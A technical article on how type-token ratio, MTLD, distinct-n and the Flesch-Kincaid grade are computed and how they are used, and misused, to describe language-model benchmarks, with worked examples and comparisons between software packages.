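# Measuring lexical diversity, readability and repetition in language-model benchmarks

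## What the measures count and why benchmark authors report them

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Researchers who publish a new benchmark usually describe its text as well as its subject matter, and four numbers recur in those descriptions. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of consecutive words it takes for a running TTR to fall to a threshold, usually 0.72. The unique-bigram ratio, or distinct-2, is the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the total number of such pairs. These three measure lexical diversity, and they rise when a text is less repetitive. The Flesch-Kincaid grade measures readability as a US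 school grade, calculated from words per sentence and syllables per word, and it rises as sentences and words get longer. A paper tends to report one or two of the four.

PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish culture and language, is a typical case. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, describe 2,366 handwritten questions about 1,117 images. The questions average 18.7 words, their TTR is 0.850, and 38 per cent of them contain a subordinate construction. Kołos and colleagues conclude from these and similar figures that simple templates do not dominate the benchmark and that it supports "more demanding, context-driven reasoning".

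Other papers draw one half of that inference. *GHTM* (2025) reports a mean TTR of 0.63 and a mean MTLD of 94.4 for a Bengali dataset as evidence of a diverse vocabulary. *IP-Dialog* (2025) infers from MTLD and other lexical scores, together with semantic ones, that its dialogues cover a broad range of topics. Claims about difficulty more often rest on readability. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with several correct options, keeps only questions within a set range of readability scores, so that they will be "understandable and challenging". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade of safety-test prompts as a measure of their complexity, reasoning that small models may find complex prompts harder to follow. *VESSI* (2026), a paper on a vision-language system for surveillance and investigations, uses the same grade to assess the "semantic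 complexity" of easy, medium and hard prompt templates, although the grade is calculated from sentence length and syllable count, which do not depend on meaning.

Benchmark papers report these measures partly because they are easy to compute. None of the four requires a human rater or a run of the model under test, and *Text Characterization Toolkit* (2022) describes one software package that outputs sentence counts, TTR, MTLD and the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Another reason is the growing use of language models to write test questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had one model write the user requests in their benchmark of 10,298 samples and found little variation in style. If every request of one kind opens with the same phrase, a model can learn to respond to the phrase without reasoning about the request. So they had a second model rewrite the requests, and they report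 distinct-2 and TTR as a check that the templated phrasing was gone.

### Words, word forms and model tokens

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with any passage and answer options. A token is a single occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs. A bigram is a pair of adjacent words. The question "Which of the two trains reaches the station first, the red train or the blue train?" has 16 tokens. "The" occurs four times and "train" twice, so there are 12 types and the type-token ratio (TTR) is 0.75. All 15 bigrams are different, so the unique-bigram ratio is 1.0.

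In that count "train" and "trains" are separate types, because their spelling differs. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, and a count by lemma merges the two. Some researchers also remove stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "of", before they count anything. The TTR of the question depends on both decisions:

| What counts as a word | Tokens | Types | TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
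| Word forms | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Lemmas | 16 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Word forms, without "which", "of", "the", "or" | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Lemmas, without the same four words | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |

Published figures differ in these choices. *PBBQ* (2025), on a Persian benchmark of social bias, removes stop words. *Description and Comparative Analysis of QuRE* (2025), on a dataset of industrial requirements, removes stop words and numbers, then reduces the remaining words to their stems. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) keeps every word as written. All three call the result lexical diversity or richness, but a difference between two of their figures could come entirely from the counting rule.

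The choice between word forms and lemmas should matter most in a language like Polish, where one noun has many endings. Kołos and colleagues computed the TTR of their questions both ways and found 0.850 on word forms and 0.841 on lemmas. They infer from the small gap that the diversity comes mostly from vocabulary rather than inflection. This inference is weak because the questions average only 18.7 words. At that length, the gap amounts to about one merged word in every six questions. A short question rarely has room for two forms of the same noun, so the gap would probably be small whether the vocabulary of the whole set was rich or poor.

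Spelling has a similar effect. Transcripts of young children's speech sometimes preserve mispronunciations, such as "wadda" for "water", and each variant counts as a new type. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compares natural with machine-written conversation and finds higher TTRs in the natural speech of the younger age groups. It leaves open whether the children's vocabulary was more diverse or the transcribers' spelling made it look so. Typing errors and inconsistent spelling in a benchmark would also raise its TTR.

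Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into sub-word pieces, here called "model tokens". A long or rare word may become several of them. *GreekMMLU* (2026), on a Greek examination benchmark, gives question length in model tokens, counted with OpenAI's cl100k_base tokeniser. PoVisLE's 18.7 is a different kind of count, although both papers use the word "token". A TTR on model tokens would also differ from a TTR on words, because the same short fragments recur in many different words.

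The Flesch-Kincaid grade also requires the number of sentences, which programs usually count by looking for the punctuation that ends them. A multiple-choice item whose options have no full stops can therefore be counted as one very long sentence, which raises its grade.

### Pooled scores and item averages

A benchmark consists of many short texts, which researchers can score as a whole in two ways. They can join the texts into one and compute the measure once, which gives a pooled score, or compute the measure on each text separately and take the mean, which gives an item average.

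The item average and the pooled score can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark has a thousand ten-word questions, and no question repeats a word within itself. Each question has a TTR of 10/10, so the item average is 1.0. If the questions together contain 2,000 types in their 10,000 tokens, the pooled TTR is 0.2. A thousand copies of one such question would also have an item average of 1.0, but a pooled TTR of 0.001. The item average reflects repetition within questions but not between them. The pooled score reflects both, but it depends heavily on the size of the benchmark, because TTR falls as a text gets longer. Length affects item averages too. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports a TTR of 0.76 for source texts of 95 tokens and 0.70 for the 142-token profiles that a model wrote from them, and attributes the drop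 to the added length and grammar.

*TF1-EN-3M* (2025), which describes a training set of machine-written fables, shows how large the gap between pooled and per-text TTR can be in real data. A sample of 10,000 fables has 3,247,287 tokens and 11,268 types, for a pooled TTR of about 0.003, while the average TTR of a single fable is 0.452. Both figures are needed to see that each fable is fairly varied but the fables share a small vocabulary.

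Papers do not always state whether a score is pooled over the whole dataset or averaged over items, but the size of the dataset often makes this clear. PoVisLE reports a TTR of 0.85 for questions that total about 44,000 words, and a pooled TTR that high would require more than 37,000 different word forms. The figure is almost certainly an item average, so it cannot support the claim that the questions avoid templates. Questions made from a single template, such as "Who painted the picture on the left?" with one word changed each time, would score higher. Better evidence for the claim is that people wrote the questions by hand and were instructed to vary them.

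Huang and colleagues report both kinds of score. For their larger group of requests, the average TTR per request is 0.753 and distinct-2 is 0.223. Within a single text, pairs of words repeat less often than single words, as in the fables, where the averages are 0.827 for pairs and 0.452 for words. In the requests, the score for pairs is lower than the score for words, which suggests that distinct-2 was pooled over 6,700 texts and is not comparable with the average TTR.

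The average TTR per item is almost uninformative when items are very short. The idiom study above computes TTR on each item of three French test sets. Two have vocabularies of 25,181 and 21,452 words and the third has only 2,855, yet the average TTR is similar in all three. The items in the two larger sets average five and four words, and few phrases that short repeat a word.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that play patients with depression. It computes MTLD on each conversation and again on all conversations joined together. The researchers interpret a joined score below the average of the separate scores as suggesting that the patients share some of their vocabulary.

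### Variety of wording, variety of tasks and difficulty

All these counts concern words, so they don't measure how varied or difficult a benchmark's tasks are. A hundred requests in different styles can all ask for the sum of two numbers. Very different tasks can also share nearly identical wording, since "Is this argument valid?" may introduce a syllogism or a page of topology. Difficulty is separate from readability too. "What is the last digit of the millionth prime?" is short and plainly worded but takes some calculation, while "Identify the municipality constituting the administrative capital of the French Republic" is far harder to read but has an obvious answer.

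Some benchmark papers treat these properties separately. Huang and colleagues distinguish diversity of scenarios, manipulation strategies and language, and they measure scenario coverage by how evenly the samples fall across 42 categories, without reference to vocabulary. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), on data for models that turn a user's request into a call to another program, scores the values in the requests separately from their phrasing. Unlike most papers, it also treats a wide spread of Flesch-Kincaid grades as evidence of diversity, whatever the average grade.

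A benchmark can score high for varied wording while covering a narrow range of topics. *LiveRAG* (2025) compares 895 machine-written questions with equal-sized samples from established question-answering benchmarks. The machine-written questions scored competitively on linguistic diversity measures even though they came from a limited set of topics.

Item difficulty here means how often a stated set of models answers an item wrongly, so measuring it requires the models' answers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) reports such figures, but it follows the convention of educational testing, in which "difficulty" is the proportion of correct answers and a high value marks an easy item. On one middle-school physics standard, the models answered about 3 per cent of recall questions wrongly and 14 per cent of questions that asked them to apply the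 same material. The error rate depends on both the item and the models tested, so it falls when better models are tested, while the item's TTR and Flesch-Kincaid grade stay the same.

Papers that report text scores as signs of difficulty sometimes also identify other sources of it. *SATA-BENCH* filters its questions by readability but attributes most of their difficulty to how confusing the answer options are, and uses a separate score for that confusion to balance the benchmark. *BioMol-MQA* (2025), a benchmark on drugs and proteins, presents a TTR of 0.84 on questions averaging 66.6 tokens as a reflection of "linguistic and semantic complexities". However, its human evaluator found questions that need one reasoning step harder than those that need two or three, because the longer chains supplied more information. This is one person's judgement about difficulty for people, but it shows that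 even the number of reasoning steps can be a poor guide to difficulty.

There is still some reason to expect wording and difficulty to be connected. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) studies questions that specify what a knowledge base must answer, and it scores the complexity of what each question requires separately from the question's vocabulary, syntax and reading grade. Questions about one subject area scored highest on nearly all of these measures for nearly every model that wrote them. Demanding subjects may tend to involve long words and long sentences, in which case a reading grade would partly indicate difficulty without causing it.

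Text with lower lexical diversity is not always easier to read. *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) compared a collection of 96,196 machine-written documents with an older collection by human writers. The machine-written documents had lower lexical diversity but required a higher level of education to read. Treating both measures as signs of "complexity" would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which collection is more complex.

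### Origins of the measures

The measures were originally developed for other purposes. Wendell Johnson, an American speech researcher, proposed the type-token ratio in 1944 for studying language behaviour, and Mildred Templin applied it to young children's speech in 1957. The grade formulas came from work on reading material for schools and the armed forces. Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease score in 1948. According to *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed it into a grade-level formula in 1975, and *VESSI* traces the coefficients to US Navy technical documents. MTLD dates from Philip McCarthy's work in 2005. Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced distinct-n, which generalises distinct-2 to sequences of n words, in 2016 for dialogue systems, which tended to give the same bland replies to different inputs.

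None of these researchers designed their measures to describe tests for language models, so using them on benchmarks requires separate evidence. For variety, that evidence should show whether a benchmark with a higher score has more varied wording or tasks, or whether its authors only used shorter items, fewer items or a different counting rule. For difficulty, it should show whether models give more wrong answers to items with higher scores and, if they do, whether the wording causes the errors or is just more common in items on harder subjects.

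## How type-token ratio, MTLD and unique-bigram ratio are computed

Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis illustrate MTLD with the phrase "of the people by the people for the people", which is short enough to score by hand on the other measures too.

### Type-token ratio and distinct-n

The phrase has nine tokens and five types ("of", "the", "people", "by" and "for"), so its TTR is 5/9, or 0.556.

A text of N tokens contains N − 1 bigrams, so this nine-token example has eight. "The people" occurs three times and five other pairs occur once each, so there are six distinct pairs and the unique-bigram ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. A program that divided by the number of words instead of pairs would report 6/9, or 0.667. The difference is negligible in long texts but large in a short question.

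Distinct-n applies the same division to sequences of n words, or n-grams, so distinct-1 is the TTR. Distinct-3 of the phrase is 7/7, or 1.0, because no sequence of three words occurs twice. The score usually rises with n, since a longer sequence repeats only if all its words recur in the same order. Some researchers prefer to report the repetition rate, which is one minus distinct-n and so rises with repetition. For word pairs in the phrase, the repetition rate is 0.25.

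Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, call the same ratio Unique-n and average it over n = 1, 2 and 3. For the phrase, that average would be 0.769. Some of the models they compare write longer texts than others, which would distort the comparison, so for each n they compute the ratio on a random sample of 40,000 n-grams. A benchmark paper that reports distinct-2 on all its items without fixing the sample size does not control for text length.

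### MTLD, word by word

To compute MTLD, a program recalculates the TTR after every word. When the TTR falls below 0.72, the stretch of text up to that point counts as one factor, and the calculation restarts with the next word. The program then repeats the procedure from the last word to the first.

| Step | Forward pass | Running TTR | Backward pass | Running TTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | of | 1/1 = 1.00 | people | 1/1 = 1.00 |
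| 2 | the | 2/2 = 1.00 | the | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | people | 3/3 = 1.00 | for | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 4 | by | 4/4 = 1.00 | people | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | the | 4/5 = 0.80 | the | 3/5 = 0.60, factor ends |
| 6 | people | 4/6 = 0.67, factor ends | by | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 7 | for | 1/1 = 1.00 | people | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 8 | the | 2/2 = 1.00 | the | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 9 | people | 3/3 = 1.00 | of | 4/4 = 1.00 |

Each pass completes one factor and leaves a few words over. This remainder counts as a partial factor, in proportion to how far its TTR has fallen from 1 towards the threshold:

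partial factor = (1 − TTR of the remainder) / (1 − 0.72)

A remainder with a TTR of 0.887, for example, has fallen by 0.113 of the 0.28 needed for a full factor, so it counts as 0.404 of a factor. In the phrase, neither remainder repeats a word, so both have a TTR of 1 and count as zero.

The score for each pass is the number of tokens in the whole text divided by the number of factors, and MTLD is the mean of the two scores. Both passes give 9/1, so the phrase's MTLD is 9. This is higher than the lengths of the completed factors, six and five words, because the leftover words increase the token count but not the factor count.

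A longer text shows the partial factors at work. The following invented arithmetic question has 43 tokens, counting each number as a word:

> A farmer sells apples and pears at a market. On Monday she sells 12 apples and 5 pears. On Tuesday she sells 9 apples and twice as many pears as on Monday. How many pears does she sell on the two days together?

The 43-word passage has 25 types, for a TTR of 0.581, and 37 distinct word pairs out of 42, for a unique-bigram ratio of 0.881. In the forward pass of MTLD, the running TTR is 13/18, or 0.722, at the end of the second sentence. The next word, "On", is a repeat, so the TTR falls to 13/19, or 0.684, which ends the first factor. The remaining 24 words include 19 types. Their TTR of 0.792 counts as 0.744 of a factor, so the forward score is 43/1.744, or 24.7.

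The backward pass completes one factor after 28 words, at the "and" before "5 pears". The remaining 15 words have a TTR of 0.8 and count as 0.714 of a factor, so the backward score is 43/1.714, or 25.1. The MTLD of the question is therefore 24.9.

The two passes sometimes differ more than this. *Notebook Example*, in the documentation for the Python package LexicalRichness, gives an MTLD of 46.79 for a passage of 57 words and 39 types. Going forward, the running TTR falls below the threshold only at the 55th word, and the last two words add nothing to the factor count, so the score is 57. Going backward, it reaches the threshold after 25 words, and the score is 36.6. The average is far from both scores because so short a text completes only one factor in each direction, and where that factor ends depends on a few repeated words.

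The same passage exposes an ambiguity in the procedure. After 25 words of the backward pass there are 18 types, so the running TTR is exactly 0.72. According to the documentation, a factor ends when the TTR falls below the threshold, but the published score of 46.79 results only if the factor ends at exactly 0.72. If the TTR has to fall below 0.72, the factor ends one word later and the MTLD is 48.01. The source code of textacy, another Python package, applies this stricter rule, so the two programs would give scores 1.2 points apart for the same list of words. The scores can differ for this reason only when the length of a stretch is a multiple of 25 words, since no other length gives a ratio of exactly 0.72.

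### Moving-average versions

The moving-average TTR, or MATTR, is the mean TTR of a fixed-size window that moves through the text one word at a time. With a window of five words, the phrase "of the people by the people for the people" has five windows, whose TTRs are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The MATTR is 0.72, which matches the MTLD threshold only by coincidence. The MATTR is 1.0 with a window of three words, because no window contains a repeat, and 0.556 with a window of nine, which covers the whole phrase.

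A MATTR figure therefore means little without its window size. In Kyle's documentation for the Python package *lexical diversity*, a 180-word passage about Colorado has a MATTR of 0.721 with a 50-word window and 0.796 with a 25-word window. Its plain TTR is 0.578.

Bestgen points out in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that MATTR also gives words near the beginning and end of a text less weight than words in the middle. In a 60-word item, the first word belongs to only one of the eleven 50-word windows, while the thirtieth belongs to all eleven. Many benchmark items begin with the passage and end with the question, so the question would count less than the middle of the passage.

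MTLD also has a moving-average version, which starts a new factor at every word, rather than where the previous factor ended, and averages the factor lengths. One variant does this in both directions. Another, called MTLD-MA-Wrap in the package TAALED (Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Lexical Diversity), returns to the beginning of the text when it reaches the end, so it needs no partial factors. On the nine-word phrase, six of the nine starting points give a factor of six words and three give a factor of five. The mean is 5.67, compared with 9 under the original procedure.

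The difference is smaller in longer texts. For the Colorado passage, Kyle gives 36.5 with the original procedure, 35.5 with the two-directional moving average and 33.7 with the wrapped version. A score reported only as "MTLD" could come from any of the three.

### What each measure registers and misses

TTR does not depend on word order. Rearranging the phrase as "the the the people people people of by for" leaves its TTR at 0.556. Its MTLD falls from 9 to 4.5 because the repeated words are now adjacent, so each pass completes two factors.

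Bestgen divides measures of lexical diversity into global ones, which reflect repetition anywhere in a text, and local ones, which reflect it only within a limited stretch. TTR is global, as is HD-D, the expected TTR of a random sample of fixed size, usually 42 tokens. MTLD and MATTR are local. If the conclusion of an essay repeats most of the introduction, only the global measures reflect the repetition.

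MTLD is therefore poor at detecting duplicate items in a benchmark. Appending a complete copy of a 10,000-word benchmark to the original file doubles the number of tokens but adds no types, so the pooled TTR falls by exactly half. The unique-bigram ratio falls by almost exactly half. MTLD hardly changes, because the number of factors doubles along with the number of tokens. The same would happen, on a smaller scale, if a model writing test questions repeated one it had written several hundred words earlier.

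The unique-bigram ratio adds information about phrasing. Compare two lists of eight words:

- red box, blue lid, red lid, blue box
- red box, blue lid, red box, blue lid

Both lists have a TTR of 0.5 and an MTLD of 8. In the first list, every pair of adjacent words is different, so the unique-bigram ratio is 1.0. The second has only four distinct pairs out of seven, for a ratio of 0.571. Because the ratio is sensitive to repeated phrases, it is better suited than TTR to finding templates, but it detects only exact repetition. If one word in a template changes, as in "the price of tea in" and "the price of rice in", the pairs containing that word count as new.

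None of the measures depends on what the words mean. "Buy" and "purchase" are two types, and "bank" is one type whether it means a riverbank or a lender. Bestgen notes that similarity in meaning among a text's words is also relevant to its lexical diversity, but that researchers still use type and token counts while others work on measuring that similarity.

All three scores depend only on the pattern of repetition, so replacing a word throughout a text with another that does not already occur in it does not change them. If every "pears" in the farmer's question became "eigenvectors" or a meaningless string of letters, the TTR, MTLD and unique-bigram ratio would stay at 0.581, 24.9 and 0.881. A rare technical term affects these scores no more than a common noun does, although it may matter a great deal to someone answering the question.

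### Scores on short items

MTLD is undefined for a text that never repeats a word. The running TTR stays at 1, so there are no complete or partial factors, and the formula divides by zero. Many benchmark questions are short enough for this to happen. For example, MTLD is undefined for "Which planet has most moons?" but can be computed for "Which planet in the solar system has the most moons?" because "the" appears twice.

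A program must then follow some convention, and each of the obvious ones distorts an item average:

- Leaving the item out removes precisely the items without repetition, so the average of the rest is too low.
- Using the item's length as its score gives a 12-word question with no repetition a score of 12, about half that of the farmer's question, which repeats 18 of its 43 words.
- Returning zero ranks the item as more repetitive than any other.

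The textacy library adds 0.000001 to the number of factors to avoid dividing by zero. A 12-word question with no repeated word therefore has an MTLD of 12 million. If the other 99 questions in a benchmark each scored 50, this question would raise the item average to about 120,000. A researcher would at least notice a figure that large, whereas the other conventions produce plausible numbers.

Items that repeat a word or two do have a score, but it depends heavily on their length. If an item has N tokens, of which R repeat an earlier word, and its running TTR never falls below the threshold, the formula simplifies to:

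MTLD = 0.28 × N² / R

A 12-word question with one repeated word scores 40.3, and a 20-word question with one repeat scores 112. Very few readers would call the 20-word question's vocabulary almost three times as diverse. A second repeat would halve either score. The 0.28 in the formula is one minus the threshold, so lowering the threshold to 0.66 would raise all these scores by about 21 per cent.

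Some versions of MTLD set a minimum factor length. In the version Bestgen describes, the program tests each factor's TTR only from the tenth token onwards, so two or three early repeats can't end a factor after a few words.

The ten-token minimum changes the scores of short questions. "Which of the two trains reaches the station first, the red train or the blue train?" has 16 tokens. Without a minimum, the forward pass completes no factor and gives 17.9. The backward pass completes a factor after seven words, at the second "the" from the end, and gives 11.5, for an MTLD of 14.7. With the minimum, that factor ends at the tenth word, the backward score is 16, and the MTLD is 17.0. The nine-word phrase that McCarthy and Jarvis use is too short to complete a factor under this rule.

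A minimum factor length does not help with items that repeat no words, so researchers also set a minimum length for the whole text. TAALED's documentation recommends at least 50 tokens for MTLD and MATTR. For a study of simulated patients, Hoang and colleagues joined all of a patient's messages in a conversation before scoring them and excluded conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens. Most benchmark questions would be too short for either minimum. Questions in the Polish benchmark PoVisLE average 18.7 words, and those in BioMol-MQA average 66.6 tokens, which meets only the lower minimum.

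MATTR fails less visibly on short texts. When a text is shorter than the window, textacy issues a warning and shrinks the window to the length of the text, so the score becomes an ordinary TTR. Averaging MATTR over 20-word questions therefore gives the same result as averaging TTR. In a benchmark with both short and long items, some scores would come from 50-word windows and others from whole questions of various lengths.

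The unique-bigram ratio is also undefined for a one-word answer option, which contains no word pairs, but it can be computed for any text of at least two words.

### Joining items into one text

Researchers can avoid undefined scores by pooling items, but joining them creates word pairs that appear in no single item. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 questions of the form "What is the capital of Peru?", each with a different one-word country. The questions themselves contain 500 word pairs. Four pairs recur in every question and the fifth is always new, so 104 pairs are distinct and the unique-bigram ratio is 0.208.

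If a program joins the questions into one text before counting, it also counts 99 false pairs, such as "Peru what" and "Chile what", which are all different because each begins with a different country. The count rises to 203 distinct pairs out of 599 and the ratio to 0.339, which makes the same questions appear much less repetitive.

Joins can also lower the ratio. If every item begins with "question" and ends with "answer", every join adds the same pair, "answer question". The error is larger for shorter items because each item adds about one false pair. That is roughly one pair in six for the capital questions, but one in 43 for questions as long as the farmer's. Listing the pairs within each item separately and then combining the lists avoids the error.

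Word pairs can also cross sentence boundaries within an item. Three of the 42 pairs in the farmer's question do this, such as "market on". Excluding them would lower the ratio from 0.881 to 0.872.

Pooling also makes MTLD depend on the order of the items, because factors continue from one question into the next. In a file that lists the 100 capital questions consecutively, a factor ends every nine or ten words. Scattering those questions among others with different wording would raise the file's MTLD but leave its TTR unchanged, so a pooled MTLD can reflect whether the benchmark was sorted by question type. Averaging the forward and backward passes does not remove the effect, because the same questions are adjacent in both directions.

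### Differences between programs

Researchers usually compute these measures with existing software, and the packages prepare text differently. *Analyze lexical diversity* (Michalke) documents the methods of koRpus, an R package. The other four packages below run in Python. The entry for TAALED describes the text preparation its documentation recommends, which uses a companion package.

| Program | Removed before counting | What counts as a type | MATTR window |
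|---|---|---|---|
| TAALED | Most punctuation, misspelled words | Lemma with its part of speech | 50 |
| koRpus | Punctuation | Word form; lemmas optional | 100 |
| LexicalRichness | Punctuation, numbers | Word form | 25 in its example |
| lexical-diversity | Punctuation | Word form; lemmas optional | 50 |
| textacy | Punctuation | Word form | 50 |

All five ignore capital letters by default. They differ in how they treat numbers, but this shows only in the token counts. LexicalRichness counts 57 words in its sample passage, excluding the dates, page number and threshold values. lexical-diversity counts 180 tokens in the Colorado passage, including dates and other numerals.

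Part-of-speech tags separate words that share a spelling, such as "can" the verb and "can" the container. They also separate some uses that most readers would consider one word. In the sample text for TAALED, "be" as a main verb and "be" as an auxiliary count as different types. The package's spelling check may remove, as well as misspellings, rare technical terms or invented names, which are common in some benchmarks.

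The programs also compute MTLD differently. The koRpus documentation describes a forward and a backward pass, and the textacy code averages the two. The TAALED documentation describes the original version as running only from beginning to end. On the 57-word sample passage from LexicalRichness, that choice alone would change the score from 46.8 to 57. The textacy code has no minimum factor length. Michalke sets a minimum of nine tokens in koRpus, but only for the moving-average version of MTLD.

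The farmer's question shows how much such choices can matter in a single item. The last two columns give its MTLD under the two readings of the threshold:

| Counting rule | Tokens | Types | TTR | MTLD, factor ends below 0.72 | MTLD, factor ends at or below 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms, ignoring case, with numbers | 43 | 25 | 0.581 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| The same, but distinguishing capitals | 43 | 27 | 0.628 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
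| Lemmas, ignoring case, with numbers | 43 | 24 | 0.558 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Word forms, ignoring case, without numbers | 40 | 22 | 0.550 | 21.3 | 20.2 |

Counting lemmas changes the first row only by merging "sell" with "sells", yet it lowers MTLD by at least a tenth. Distinguishing capitals adds only two types, "A" and "On", but raises MTLD by almost 40 per cent. The backward pass then takes 31 words to complete a factor, and none of the remaining 12 words is a repeat, so the backward score rises from 25.1 to 43. Across the table, the highest MTLD is 71 per cent above the lowest, compared with 14 per cent for TTR.

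## How the Flesch-Kincaid grade is computed and what it was fitted to

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is a weighted sum of two averages, minus a constant:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The older Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher means easier, uses the same two averages with different weights:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

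"What is the capital of France?" is one sentence of six words and eight syllables. Its grade is 2.34 + 15.73 − 15.59, or about 2.5, and its Reading Ease is 87.9. Replacing "France" with "Madagascar" adds three syllables, which raises the grade to 8.4 and lowers the Reading Ease to 45.6. Taken literally, these grades mean that the first question suits a seven-year-old and the second a thirteen-year-old. How obscure the capital is doesn't affect the grade. "What is the capital of Chad?" also scores 2.5, because "Chad" has one syllable, like "France".

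Each extra syllable raises the grade by 11.8 divided by the number of words, which is almost two grades in a six-word question but only 0.07 of a grade in a 170-word passage. Very short texts can therefore score well outside the range of 0 to 18 that *Flesch or Fumble?* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2023) gives for the grade. The question "Why?" scores −3.4, and the one-word answer "Photosynthesis" scores 43.8.

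### Converting between the two scores

Anyone who knows both averages can compute either score. One score alone does not determine the other, as Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, points out, because many combinations of sentence length and word length give the same grade. The conversion formula in *ALT* (2022), a paper on readability software for Portuguese, still requires the number of syllables per word:

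grade = 63.88 − 0.38424 × Reading Ease − 20.7 × (syllables / words)

Reading Ease gives average word length more weight relative to average sentence length than the Flesch-Kincaid grade does. One more syllable per word changes Reading Ease as much as 83 more words per sentence would, compared with 30 more words for the grade.

Two texts can therefore have the same Reading Ease and different grades. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) had three models describe the same 50 artworks for blind and partially sighted people. The first three columns below are Nagarajan's averages, and the grades follow from the formula.

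| Model | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Reading Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 1.63 | 49.95 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.1 | 1.52 | 49.47 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 1.72 | 37.35 | 14.1 |

On Reading Ease, text from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini scores almost the same, and Claude's is about 12 points harder. On the grade, GPT-5 Mini is much closer to Claude than to Gemini, because the grade gives more weight to sentence length and GPT-5 Mini writes long sentences. Results from a benchmark paper that reports only Reading Ease are therefore not directly comparable with results from one that reports only the grade.

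### The 1975 Navy study

The US Navy's training manuals were too hard for many of their readers. To help make such material easier, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, recalculated three existing formulas, including Flesch's Reading Ease, from tests of enlisted personnel. The new version of Reading Ease, now called the Flesch-Kincaid grade, gave a grade level directly, so users no longer had to look it up in a conversion table.

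The researchers tested 569 people at four technical schools on two bases, Memphis and Great Lakes, in the autumn of 1974, and kept the results of 531. Most participants had recently left high school and had spent less than six months in the Navy.

The 18 test passages came from the Navy's Rate Training Manuals and averaged 170 words. Their subjects included pipe repair, laundry, fog and when to salute. The researchers had started with 23 passages but dropped five that proved too easy or too difficult for a class of 30 psychology students. They used no electronics manuals, mostly because these were classified.

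Each participant first took the comprehension section of the Gates-McGinitie test, a standard reading test whose scores convert to US school grades. The participant then took cloze tests on nine of the 18 passages, filling in a blank at every fifth word. Only the exact word counted, apart from minor misspellings. The pass mark was 35 per cent, which earlier research had found comparable to 75 per cent on multiple-choice questions. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the participants passed. The passage on pipe repair had a grade of 6.9 and one on air currents had a grade of 16.3.

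Kincaid and colleagues then used multiple regression to find the weights for sentence length and syllables that best predicted these grades. Although 531 people took part, the regression had only 18 data points, one for each passage.

The fit was moderate. The published grades imply that the formula accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in grade between the passages. Its average error is 2.1 grades, and it is off by more than one grade on 13 of the 18 passages, even though its weights were fitted to these passages. It gives a passage on rope a grade of 11.8, compared with 16.1 in the tests, and the passage on saluting a grade of 9.3, compared with 5.8. Kincaid and colleagues nevertheless describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade.

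The weight on sentence length may also depend on the sample. The Automated Readability Index is a similar formula that uses characters per word instead of syllables per word. Adding sentence length to it raised the explained variation from 30.9 to 54.4 per cent, but an earlier Army study that graded its passages in the same way found that sentence length added almost nothing.

The coefficients therefore reflect how young American adults in the 1970s read continuous prose from Navy manuals, and Kincaid and colleagues state that the formulas are "specifically for Navy use". Judging how well the grade matches difficulty for other readers requires separate evidence. None of the passages was a question, a piece of code or a list of answer options. The lowest tested grade was 5.5, so the France question, at 2.5, falls below the range of the data.

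Kincaid and colleagues also suspected that repeated technical words inflate readability scores. A reader has to work out what "photosynthesis" means only once in a passage, but the formula counts its five syllables every time the word occurs. Many science benchmarks repeat technical terms like this.

The formula is also specific to English. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) excludes policies in other languages partly because each language would need its own valid formula. Computing a Flesch-Kincaid grade for a Polish or Greek benchmark would mean applying weights from English prose to a language with different typical word lengths.

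### Sentence boundaries in benchmark items

Under the 1975 instructions, a person counts each grammatically independent unit as a sentence. A colon can end a sentence if a complete clause follows it, but the names after "Three ships met at the appointed hour:" do not count as another sentence. A program that looks only for punctuation cannot tell these two cases apart.

The following invented multiple-choice item has 20 words, counting the option letters, and 35 syllables:

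> The gas that plants absorb from the air during photosynthesis is
>
> A) oxygen
>
> B) nitrogen
>
> C) carbon dioxide
>
> D) hydrogen

Its grade depends on where the program ends a sentence:

| Where sentences end | Sentences | Words per sentence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | 1 | 20 | 12.9 |
| After the opening line and after the last option | 2 | 10 | 9.0 |
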